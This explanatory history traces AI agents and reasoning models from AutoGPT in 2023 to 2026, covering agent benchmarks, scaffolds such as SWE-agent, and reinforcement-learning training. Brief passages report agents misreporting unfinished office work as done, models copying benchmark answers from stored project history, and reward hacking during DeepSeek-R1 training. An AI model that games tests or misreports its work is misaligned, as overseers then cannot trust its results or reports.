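Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a games and software company, released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, according to IBM's *What is AutoGPT?*. The user typed in a goal, and the program prompted a GPT model to split it into subtasks and work through them without further instructions. Sequoia Capital's *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, an investor's reading of the code, describes each agent as running in a simple loop, with an initial prompt, a list of permitted actions, a history of messages, and a workspace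 where it could write files and run code. BabyAGI, a similar project, appeared at about the same time, and both attracted a great deal of attention.

This was the Eastmere loop with more tools and a much vaguer goal, but it rarely finished anything substantial. Chatterjee wrote in *You Shouldn't Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why* that it often got stuck in loops, ran for long periods without producing results, and struck many developers as unfit for production use. Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain* attributed the problem to carrying out the plan. GPT-4 could break a goal into steps, but then it would repeat the same step over and over, or invent a step and get stuck on it, with little outside feedback to correct it. Each repetition also cost money because it required another run of the model.

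These accounts are informal and nobody counted the failures, but the point about feedback fits the planning experiments with blocks, where GPT-4 repaired most of its failed plans once a checking program reported the errors. AutoGPT usually had no such checker. If the goal was to research a market and write a business plan, nothing in the environment showed when a step had gone wrong, so GPT-4 had to judge its own work. It also hadn't been specially trained for this work, as OpenAI's function-calling models came out eleven weeks after AutoGPT.

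### The first agent benchmarks

Demonstrations of AutoGPT said little about how often agents succeeded. Three benchmarks published between July and November 2023 gave researchers something to count.

*WebArena* (2023) consists of working websites that researchers run on their own machines: a shop and its administration pages, a discussion forum, a site for software projects, a map, and reference material. The sites run on open-source software and contain data imported from real ones. Because they are self-contained, every agent gets the same pages, and no site changes or blocks the agent during a task. Each task gives the agent an instruction in plain English to carry out in a browser. One task is to find the art museums in Pittsburgh on Wikipedia, plan an efficient route between them on the map, and write the route into a file in the right software project. A program then checks the agent's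 answer or the state of the website. The best GPT-4 agent completed about 14% of the 812 tasks, whereas people completed about 78% of a sample. Telling GPT-4 that some tasks might be impossible lowered its score to about 12%.

Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) wrote 466 questions for *GAIA* that are conceptually simple for people but take some work to answer, such as finding a page, reading a table or opening a spreadsheet. Each has one short correct answer, so a program can mark it. *AIOS* (2024) describes the three levels of difficulty as up to five steps with hardly any tools, five to ten steps with several tools, and long sequences that combine many tools. People answered 92% of the questions correctly. GPT-4 with plugins, the add-on tools then available in ChatGPT, answered 15% correctly, even though a person chose suitable plugins for each question. AutoGPT, the loop that caused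 such excitement in April 2023, had to choose its own actions. A results table in *Eliza* (2025) lists its overall score as 5%, compared with 4% for GPT-4 alone. AutoGPT did worse than GPT-4 alone on the second level, and neither got anything right on the third.

The third benchmark, *AgentBench* (2023), covers more ground. It tested 27 language models in eight environments, including a command line, a database, a card game and an online shop. GPT-4 came first, well ahead of the models with downloadable weights. AgentBench ranks models against each other and has no human score, so it can't show how far GPT-4 was from a competent person. (SWE-bench, which uses real faults in software projects, also dates from 2023 but mattered more to the coding agents that followed.)

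By 2026, the gap between agents and people had closed on GAIA and nearly closed on WebArena.

| Benchmark | GPT-4, 2023 | People | Best system, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | about 14% | about 78% | 74.3% |
| GAIA | 15% | 92% | 93.4% |

The GAIA figure comes from a June 2026 entry on the official *GAIA Leaderboard*. The system combines several models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and correctly answered 88% of the questions at the hardest level. The organisers have closed the part of the leaderboard that used questions with public answers because it was "no longer informative". Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* tracks results on a harder successor, in which agents also face unclear instructions, deadlines and surroundings that change while they work.

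The highest published WebArena result listed by Steel.dev, a company that sells browser infrastructure for agents, is 74.3%, from February 2026. The system, WebTactix, ran on DeepSeek-V3.2 and completed 594 tasks. The 74.3% leaves out 13 tasks, and counting them as failures gives 73.2%.

A perfect score on the original WebArena is unrealistic because many of its tasks are faulty. *WebChoreArena* (2025) examined 229 tasks that three agents had all failed. Of these, 134 had wrong answers, ambiguous instructions or unreliable checks, which is about a fifth of all the tasks reviewed for the study. That puts the practical ceiling near 80%, and the best agents are already close to it. The checks also reject some successful runs. For *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), Gan, He and colleagues had people review GPT-5.5's failures on a subset of 165 tasks. In each of four test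 settings, the reviewers found between 9 and 14 successes that the checks had missed.

*WebArena Verified* repairs these problems by clarifying the instructions and checking the state of each website more strictly. GPT-5.4 scored 67.3% on the repaired tasks, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*. Scores on this version also depend heavily on the scaffold. In *Web$hell*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna several ways of reading and operating the same websites. The model completed 26.4% of tasks with an interface that saved cleaned-up page text, which often omits buttons and input fields, and 67.9% with one that listed each control with its label and reported what changed after every action. Similarly, on *GAIA Benchmark*, a Princeton leaderboard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64% with one scaffold and 36% with another at the same reasoning setting. A score on any of these tests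 therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold, and some of the improvement since 2023 came from better scaffolds.

Agents still fail many harder web tasks. Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) built *WebArena-Pro* because they thought older benchmarks covered too few kinds of site. It has 20 sites, modelled on services such as Slack, Figma and Airbnb, and 300 tasks, 79 of which depend on audio or video. OpenAI's Codex running GPT 6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 tied for the best score, at 62.3%.

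### Do errors compound?

A popular argument held that the agents of 2023 failed for a mathematical reason that better prompts could not fix. It applied to agents the formula $p^n$ that Dziri and colleagues used for long multiplication, where $p$ is the reliability per step and $n$ the number of steps. For 20 steps,

$$0.95^{20}\approx 0.36\qquad\qquad 0.99^{20}\approx 0.82$$

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would fail nearly two thirds of such tasks. A modest gain in reliability per step produces a large gain over a whole task, so going from 95% to 99% more than doubles the success rate.

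Of the formula's two assumptions, independent errors at a fixed rate and no repairs, the second matters most. Suppose the agent notices and repairs a share $d$ of its errors before they do any harm. Its effective reliability per step is then

$$1-(1-p)(1-d)$$

and with $p$ still at 95%, the results over 20 steps are very different:

| Share of errors repaired | Effective reliability per step | Success over 20 steps |
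|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 60% |
| 80% | 99% | 82% |
| 95% | 99.75% | 95% |

Fixing four out of five errors helps an agent as much as making one-fifth as many errors. Fixing them takes extra steps, but usually only a few if the agent is expected to make one error every 20 steps.

The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. An agent that gets every step right on half its tasks and 90% of steps right on the other half still averages 95%, but it completes 56% of 20-step tasks because its errors are concentrated in the same tasks. One error can also lead to others, because once a mistaken belief is in the history, the agent is more likely to take further steps based on it. AutoGPT's loops are an extreme case, in which the agent keeps repeating a failed action and giving it another hundred steps won't help.

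The argument describes an agent that cannot recover from mistakes fairly well, and AutoGPT came close to being one, but it does not apply well to language models in general. The GPT-5 plan of 1,729 valid steps is evidence against it, although that was a written plan with no outside feedback. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, later found that newer models repeated failed actions much less often than GPT-4 had.

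However, web agents still recover from mistakes unreliably. Gan and colleagues examined 102 failed GPT-5.5 runs and marked the first error in each that seriously reduced the chance of finishing. Endless scrolling, abandoned searches and premature answers were among the most common. The first few actions usually brought the most progress, while later ones more often went on checking, recovery and repeated exploration. So GPT-5.5 did try to repair its mistakes, which the simple formula rules out, but it often failed. Raising the limit from 15 actions to 25 barely changed the human-checked success rate, which went from 35.2% to 34.5%. When the model also had written guidance on how to do such tasks, the same increase raised the rate only from 37.0% to 38.2%. These scores are low for a 2026 model, probably in part because of the short limits and the particular scaffold. But ten more actions should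 have helped more if the agent had mainly lacked time to recover.

To repair an error, an agent has to detect it and undo it. Neither is especially easy on web pages, where a click that does nothing often produces no error message and an order can't be recalled once it has shipped. Both are much easier in software development. A failing test shows that something is wrong and often where, and a version-control system can restore any earlier state of the code.

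## 2024: better interfaces for agents, and models trained to use them

GitHub, the site where most open-source programmers keep their code, has records of a great many software fixes. Someone reports a problem (an issue), someone else submits a change (a pull request), and tests show whether the change works. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned these records into the benchmark that researchers used most to measure the progress of coding agents, until it stopped being useful in 2026.

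SWE-bench draws its 2,294 tasks from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. Each task comes from an accepted pull request that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, and at least one test had to fail without the rest of the change and pass with it. The model receives the issue, which averages 195 words, and the project as it stood before the repair, which averages 438,000 lines. A program then applies the model's edit and runs tests that the model hasn't seen, including a median of 51 that check that older features still work. The developers' repairs added or removed 33 lines on average.

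The best score in October 2023 was 1.96%, from Anthropic's Claude 2, which was not run as an agent. A search program picked files that shared words with the issue, and the model had to write the whole edit in one go without running any code. Missing the right files was part of the problem, but Claude 2 still solved only 4.8% when Jimenez and colleagues gave it the files that needed editing. The edit format was also part of it, because the standard patching program rejected more than half of Claude 2's edits before any test ran. The 1.96% is therefore weak evidence of what the same model might have done if it could explore the code and test its changes.

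### SWE-agent

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, left the model alone and redesigned what it worked with. Their argument was that human programmers don't use a bare command line either. They use editors built around human strengths and weaknesses, and a language model has different ones. A person can skim past irrelevant output, for example, whereas every line a model reads takes up context and may distract it. The scaffold ran the ReAct loop, with one thought and one command per step, and changed the following:

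| | Ordinary command line | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | May print many irrelevant lines | `find_file`, `search_file` and `search_dir` return at most 50 matches; beyond that, the model gets only a request to search more narrowly |
| Reading | Often prints the whole file | `open` shows 100 numbered lines, with the file's path and the number of lines above and below |
| Editing | Rewrites the file or substitutes text, and prints nothing | `edit 404:407` replaces those lines and shows the result |
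| Broken code | Saves it | A syntax checker discards the edit and shows the error, with the code before and after |
| No output | Prints nothing | A message confirms that the command ran successfully |
| History | Keeps everything | All but the last five outputs shrink to one line each |

With GPT-4 Turbo as the model, SWE-agent solved 12.5% of the full benchmark. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 more self-contained tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.7% with retrieved files, 11.0% with a command line and 18.0% with SWE-agent. (The paper's headline gain of 10.7 points over the command line uses a version without a worked example in the prompt. With one, the gain is 7.)

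Yang and colleagues then changed one feature at a time:

| Version of SWE-agent | Solved on Lite |
|---|---|
| Complete | 18.0% |
| No worked example | 16.3% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| No syntax check | 15.0% |
| Full history kept | 15.0% |
| 30 lines shown at a time | 14.3% |
| Whole file shown | 12.7% |
| Search results shown one by one | 12.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |

Three points is only nine tasks here, so some of the smaller differences may be chance, but the large ones are informative. The agent did worse with search results shown one by one, as in editors made for people, than with no search commands at all, because GPT-4 Turbo tended to step through every match until it ran short of money or context.

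The runs also provide data on compounding errors. In about half of them, the syntax checker rejected at least one edit. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one rejection the chance fell to 57.2%. Errors therefore tended to follow other errors, though the agent could often recover. Strings of failed edits made up 23% of the failures on Lite, while 52% were fixes that ran but were wrong or too narrow. A better editor can help with failed edits, but it can't do much when the model misunderstands the bug.

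### Did the model need to be an agent at all?

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, doubted it. They thought the models of the time were poor at choosing their own next step and at noticing when a step had gone wrong, so they fixed the steps in advance:

1. **Locate.** GPT-4o reads a list of the project's files and picks suspicious ones, with help from a search program. It then sees only the headings of the functions and classes in those files, narrows the choice, and finally reads the remaining code to choose where to edit.
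2. **Repair.** It writes 40 candidate fixes, each consisting of a passage to find and its replacement.
3. **Check.** A program runs the project's existing tests on every candidate, along with a test that GPT-4o wrote to reproduce the bug. The most common fix among the survivors wins.

Agentless solved 32.0% of Lite, more than any open-source agent at the time, at $0.70 per task. Some commercial systems scored higher. SWE-agent with GPT-4 had solved 18.0% at $2.51 per task. The result counted against agents, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the agent loop, because Agentless generated 40 candidates and chose one by vote, while SWE-agent submitted a single answer. The tests that Agentless generated were also unreliable. Of the 213 that reproduced a bug, only 94 passed when the developers' actual fix was applied.

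The results from these two papers make it possible to change the model or the scaffold alone:

| Held fixed | Changed | Score on Lite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Retrieved files → command line → SWE-agent | 2.7% → 11.0% → 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | Moatless, another agent scaffold → Agentless | 24.7% → 32.0% |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4 → Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.0% → 23.0% |
| Moatless | GPT-4o → Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.7% → 26.7% |
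| SWE-agent | GPT-4 Turbo → Claude 3 Opus | 18.0% → 13.0% |

In mid-2024, the choice of scaffold mattered more than the choice among leading models. But these models were all released within about a year of each other, so the table probably understates how much a new generation of models can add. The last row is also a little unfair to Claude 3 Opus, because Yang and colleagues had tuned their interface for GPT-4 Turbo.

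Scaffolds can still make a large difference. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a neutral scaffold and 99.9% with OpenAI's own on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games (Digital Matters, *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). To compare the models themselves, the SWE-bench website now runs all of them in one minimal scaffold by default.

### The Verified tasks and a simpler scaffold

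Many SWE-bench tasks turned out to be unfair. One was based on a report that an option called `copy` had no effect. To pass the hidden test, the code had to give a warning in the exact words the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers per task. OpenAI removed a task if any one of its reviewers had a serious objection. Reviewers objected to the tests in 61% of tasks and to vague descriptions in 38%. OpenAI removed 68% of the reviewed tasks and published 500 of the rest in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

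GPT-4o with Agentless scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The model and scaffold were the same, so results from before and after August 2024 shouldn't be plotted on one curve. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the screening mostly removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. Verified still consisted of fairly short tasks. The developers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take under 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

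That October, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49%, against a previous best of 45%. Anthropic gave it a short prompt and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files, and let it work in any order until it decided it had finished or ran out of context. Engineers put a lot of work into making the tools hard to misuse. The model sometimes got file paths wrong after changing folders, so the engineers made the editing tool accept only complete paths. To edit a file, the model gave an old passage and a new one, and the tool made the change only if the old passage appeared exactly once.

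Agentless took decisions away from the model because models handled them badly. OpenAI used it to show what GPT-4o could do, but two months later a scaffold that gave nearly all of those decisions back to the model took the lead. The most likely reason is that the newer scaffold used a better model. Anthropic's engineers noticed that this model corrected itself more often and tried different solutions, while older models tended to get stuck repeating a mistake. This persistence was expensive, as some successful runs took hundreds of turns.

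### How SWE-bench wore out

Scores kept rising, helped by later reasoning models. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* collects Anthropic's announced results, and Digital Applied's *SWE-Bench vs Terminal-Bench* (2026) adds a result for Claude Opus 4.7.

| Date | System | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2, no agent loop | Original | 1.96% |
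| May 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent | Original | 12.5% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o, Agentless | Verified | 33.2% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | Verified | 49% |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Verified | 63.7% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Verified | 80.9% |
| By May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Verified | 87.6% |

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, despite the earlier screening. In one task, the hidden tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which did not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail.

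The other problem was contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test what three models could reproduce about the tasks, and for some tasks, all three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the issue. Gemini 3 Flash could do this from a task's identification number. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, its intermediate steps show it recalling that a later version of the software had an option called `edit_only`, which the hidden tests required but the issue did not mention.

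About 82 tasks in the audit were faulty, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that had neither memorized nor guessed the missing details should score at most about 84%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.6%. Differences between models at this level may partly reflect differences in their training data. The climb from 2% to about 80% is much too large to explain this way, especially as agents also improved on newer tests.

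OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a set of longer tasks that the data company Scale AI had introduced in *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025). The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, less than five months after recommending the benchmark, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. In one, the description specified a single space but the hidden test required two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Some tests were too lax and let incomplete fixes through. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro in June because some models were copying the answer from the project's stored history of changes.

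All these tasks came from public fixes, and the original developers wrote each fix's tests to check that one change. Newer benchmarks mostly avoid such tasks. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes Artificial Analysis's switch to DeepSWE, whose 113 problems come from private code. FrontierCode grades code quality as well as behaviour. Its prompts are a third as long as SWE-bench Pro's, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, so the agent has to work out more of what the project's maintainers want.

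*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) had working engineers write 100 new tasks, picked to be hard for current models. The median solution changes 471 lines. Of the seven models run in the same scaffold, Claude Opus 5.5 (67.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (63.7%) scored highest, but their scores are too close to rank one above the other. These scores include partial credit, so they are not comparable with the SWE-bench numbers.

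### Computer use and the Model Context Protocol

Most software has no command line or set of tools for a model to call. In October 2024, along with the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic introduced computer use, which lets a model use software through the screen, as a person does. The scaffold sends the model a screenshot. The model replies with a tool call such as `{"action": "left_click", "coordinate": [412, 388]}`, and the scaffold moves the real pointer, clicks, and sends back a new screenshot. Other calls type text, press keys or scroll. This is the usual agent loop with images as the tool results. The hard part is reading the screen correctly and giving the right coordinates.

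The usual test was *OSWorld* (2024), which has 369 tasks on working computers, many involving several programs, and uses a script to check the outcome. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 14.9% of the tasks, and people completed about 72%. Cross (2026) reported in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* that by August 2026 an agent called Sai had reached 73% on a newer version, OSWorld 2.0, and GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 62.6%. The human figure is from the old version, so Sai's score doesn't show that it matches people.

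Agents do better at routine office work. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), the best models scored 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. They lost most of the remaining points by misreading the page, and usually still reported the work as done. With code tools, the same models scored about two points higher at a half to a third of the cost, so an interface made for people may not be the best one for models even when they can use it well.

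*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) takes this idea further by proposing that software be redesigned so that agents can call it directly. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published as an open standard in November 2024, is a practical step towards this. Each service provides a small program, called a server, that lists its tools and their inputs in a standard format, and any compatible AI application can connect to it. Linking 10 applications to 50 services then takes 60 pieces of software, one for each application and service, instead of up to 500 separate connectors. The protocol does not help the model choose its tools well. OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025.

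### Succeeding every time

An agent that handles customers' orders usually gets one try, whereas a coding agent can often make several attempts and use tests to pick out one that worked. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer service. One language model plays a customer, and the agent talks to it while following a company's written rules and using tools to look up or change records. Afterwards a program compares the company's database with the state it should be in, so an agent that is friendly but gives the wrong refund fails the task. The benchmark has one set of tasks for a shop and another for an airline. The shop has 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 115 tasks, according to *CAST* (2026).

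Their measure of reliability, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ separate attempts at the same task. If it succeeds in $c$ of $n$ trials, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k=\underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{average}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

which is the share of all possible groups of $k$ trials that contain no failure. With 8 successes in 10 trials and $k=4$, there are 210 possible groups and 70 without a failure, which gives 33%.

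An average success rate can hide very different kinds of agent. All three of these invented ones succeed 80% of the time:

| Agent | Average | All of 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% likely to succeed on every task | 80% | 17% |
| Always succeeds on half the tasks, 60% likely on the rest | 80% | 51% |
| Always succeeds on four fifths of tasks, never on the rest | 80% | 80% |

A company could work with the third agent by learning which requests to pass to a person. The first agent might fail on any request, and one successful trial run is little evidence that the next will succeed. Yet the first agent would score over 99.99% on a measure that required only at least one success in eight tries.

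GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the τ-bench tasks, and on the shop tasks it succeeded in all eight attempts less than 25% of the time. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a later version of the benchmark that adds 114 telecom tasks. In these tasks the customer can also operate tools, so the agent may have to guide the customer through a repair.

Much stronger agents are still inconsistent on harder work. Pigott ran each of the seven models five times on every ExpertCrowd-SWE task, and on 80 of the 100 tasks no model earned full credit in all five runs.

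## Late 2024 to 2025: training models to reason by reinforcement learning

The agents of 2024 had better tools than AutoGPT, but their models had learned mostly from human-written text and from people's preferences between answers. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first prominent reasoning model, which wrote out its steps, often at length, before answering.

### Written steps, from prompting to o1

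In 2022, researchers found that models did much better on complex problems when the prompt included worked examples, or just the sentence "Let's think step by step". They called this chain-of-thought prompting, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its own reasoning model. A chain of thought is the text a model writes before giving its answer.

Writing out steps helps a language model because it does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. A model that outputs the product of two long numbers straight away must compute the first digit in a single run of the network. If it writes the partial products first, it gets many more runs, and each can use the earlier results in the context.

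Another way to use more computing power is to sample many answers and take the most common one. This raised the score of Minerva, a Google model, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems (Stanford CS224R lecture slides, 2026). The gains levelled off before 100 samples. Both methods use more inference compute, the computing power used to run a model rather than train it, without changing the model's parameters.

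OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) charts o1's accuracy on AIME, a 15-problem contest for strong American high-school students. Accuracy rose steadily with the computing power used for reinforcement learning and with the amount used to answer each question. The charts plot computing power on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computing power by roughly the same factor.

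| AIME 2024 | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer per problem | 9.3% | 74.4% |
| Most common of 64 answers | 13.4% | 83.3% |
| Best of 1,000 answers, chosen by a trained scoring function | not given | 93% |

Sampling 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score by only about four points, while o1 scored some 65 points higher than GPT-4o when each model gave a single answer. (Elsewhere on the same page, OpenAI gives GPT-4o's single-answer score as 12%.) Extra inference compute therefore helped a lot only after the model had been trained to use it.

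A version of o1 with further training in programming also entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, under the same rules as the human contestants. With 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points, around the middle of the field. OpenAI estimated that choosing those submissions at random would have earned 156. When allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362, enough for a gold medal. It evidently wrote many correct programs that it could not reliably distinguish from the wrong ones.

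OpenAI did not publish its training algorithm, and it showed users only a summary of each chain of thought, partly for competitive reasons. Outsiders learned much more in January 2025, when DeepSeek published a method and the resulting models.

### How the training works

DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters. In each training step, the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 attempts at each. A program rewarded correct answers, which it identified by comparing the final answer with the known one or, for programming problems, by running the code against test cases. It gave a second reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in separately marked sections. Nothing scored the reasoning itself. A training score that a program can compute is called a checkable reward, and training a model with such scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable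 rewards, or RLVR.

The next step is to decide how much each attempt should count. DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the other attempts at the same question. The result is the attempt's advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right. If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones score 0, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt then gets a normalized score of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the two correct attempts more likely and those of the six wrong ones less likely.

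| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Rare successes and rare failures get large weights. When all the attempts at a problem succeed or all fail, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the most useful problems are those it solves some of the time. More attempts help with the harder ones. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 34% with eight attempts and 56% with 16.

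The full quantity to maximise, averaged over questions, is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\text{KL}},\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of attempt $o_i$ under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The total rises when good attempts become more likely or bad ones less likely. Clipping removes any gain from moving $\rho_i$ past a set limit, which limits how much one batch of attempts can change the model. The last term penalises drift from a reference model, as in RLHF, but DeepSeek gave it a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps.

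Ordinary next-token training raises the probability of every token in someone else's text, as if each token had an advantage of +1. In RLVR, as in RLHF, the model writes the text itself and gets one score for the whole attempt, and training can lower probabilities as well as raise them. RLVR requires a way to check the answer but no example of how to reach it, so the model can learn methods that appear in no worked solution. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that human solutions can hold a model back because they often leave out the checking and rethinking that led to them.

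The signal is crude because every token in an attempt gets the same credit or blame, depending on whether the attempt was correct. Even dead ends get credit if they appear in a correct attempt. The method works because useful reasoning steps appear more often in correct attempts, and training uses a great many attempts. DeepSeek's run of 10,400 training steps produced about 5.3 million attempts.

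### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

The model from this run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, scored 15.6% on AIME 2024 at the start of training and 77.9% at the end, or 86.7% with a majority vote over 16 answers. Its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no reward depended on length. Longer attempts were presumably correct more often, so training reinforced them. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped, probably because the old limit had been cutting off attempts that would have succeeded.

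At one point in training, the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when reviewing its work. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment". In the published example, the model stops partway through some algebra and starts rechecking the problem from the beginning.

R1-Zero received no example solutions during post-training, but its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had already been trained on many. Its web data contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as many answers from OpenAI's models that people had posted online. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this exposure helped the base model generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

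R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the company first trained the base model on thousands of readable examples, then applied reinforcement learning with an extra reward for staying in one language. It next fine-tuned the model on selected good outputs and ordinary writing, and finished with more reinforcement learning that included rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

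| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred responses) | 24.7% | 87.6% |

The extra training stages made R1 a far better assistant, but they hardly changed its performance in mathematics and slightly lowered its science score. Its reasoning ability had come almost entirely from rewards based on answers that could be checked.

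Those rewards are hard to extend to work that a program can't check, such as writing. In the final stage of R1's training, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because using them for longer led to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the developers wanted. R1 also could not use tools such as search engines and calculators. DeepSeek thought this would be fairly easy to fix, and developers have since applied the same training to tool use.

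### GPQA and ARC-AGI

GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, was one of two benchmarks that did a lot to persuade people that reasoning models were a real change. OpenAI recruited people with PhDs to answer the questions, and o1 became the first model to beat such experts. It scored 77.3%, compared with 50.6% for GPT-4o. The gain was 33 points in physics and 25 in chemistry but less than 8 in biology. One would expect this pattern if the training mainly improved calculation and deduction and added few facts. OpenAI cautioned that the result did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in every respect.

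High scores on ARC-AGI were harder to attribute to memorisation, because the AI researcher François Chollet designed the test to defeat it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024, although a brute-force search through simple programs could reach about 50%. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that a preview of o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, had done far better.

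| | Samples per task | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, less computing power | 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3 preview, 172 times as much | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Person | – | – | about $5 |

The costs are later estimates based on the price of a similar OpenAI model. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, had long argued that making language models larger would not solve it. It now wrote, "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3."

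OpenAI had trained this o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and nobody has separated how much this training raised its score from how much better reasoning did. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. It scored 41% with low computing power and 53% with medium, according to The Decoder. Both scores were still many times GPT-4o's, and the price was more ordinary than the earlier o3's.

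ARC Prize, which acknowledged that it was speculating about how o3 worked, also believed that the model depended on chains of thought that human experts had written and labelled, and so could not have learned to reason by itself. A month later, R1-Zero showed that a model could learn a good deal of reasoning without such examples in post-training.

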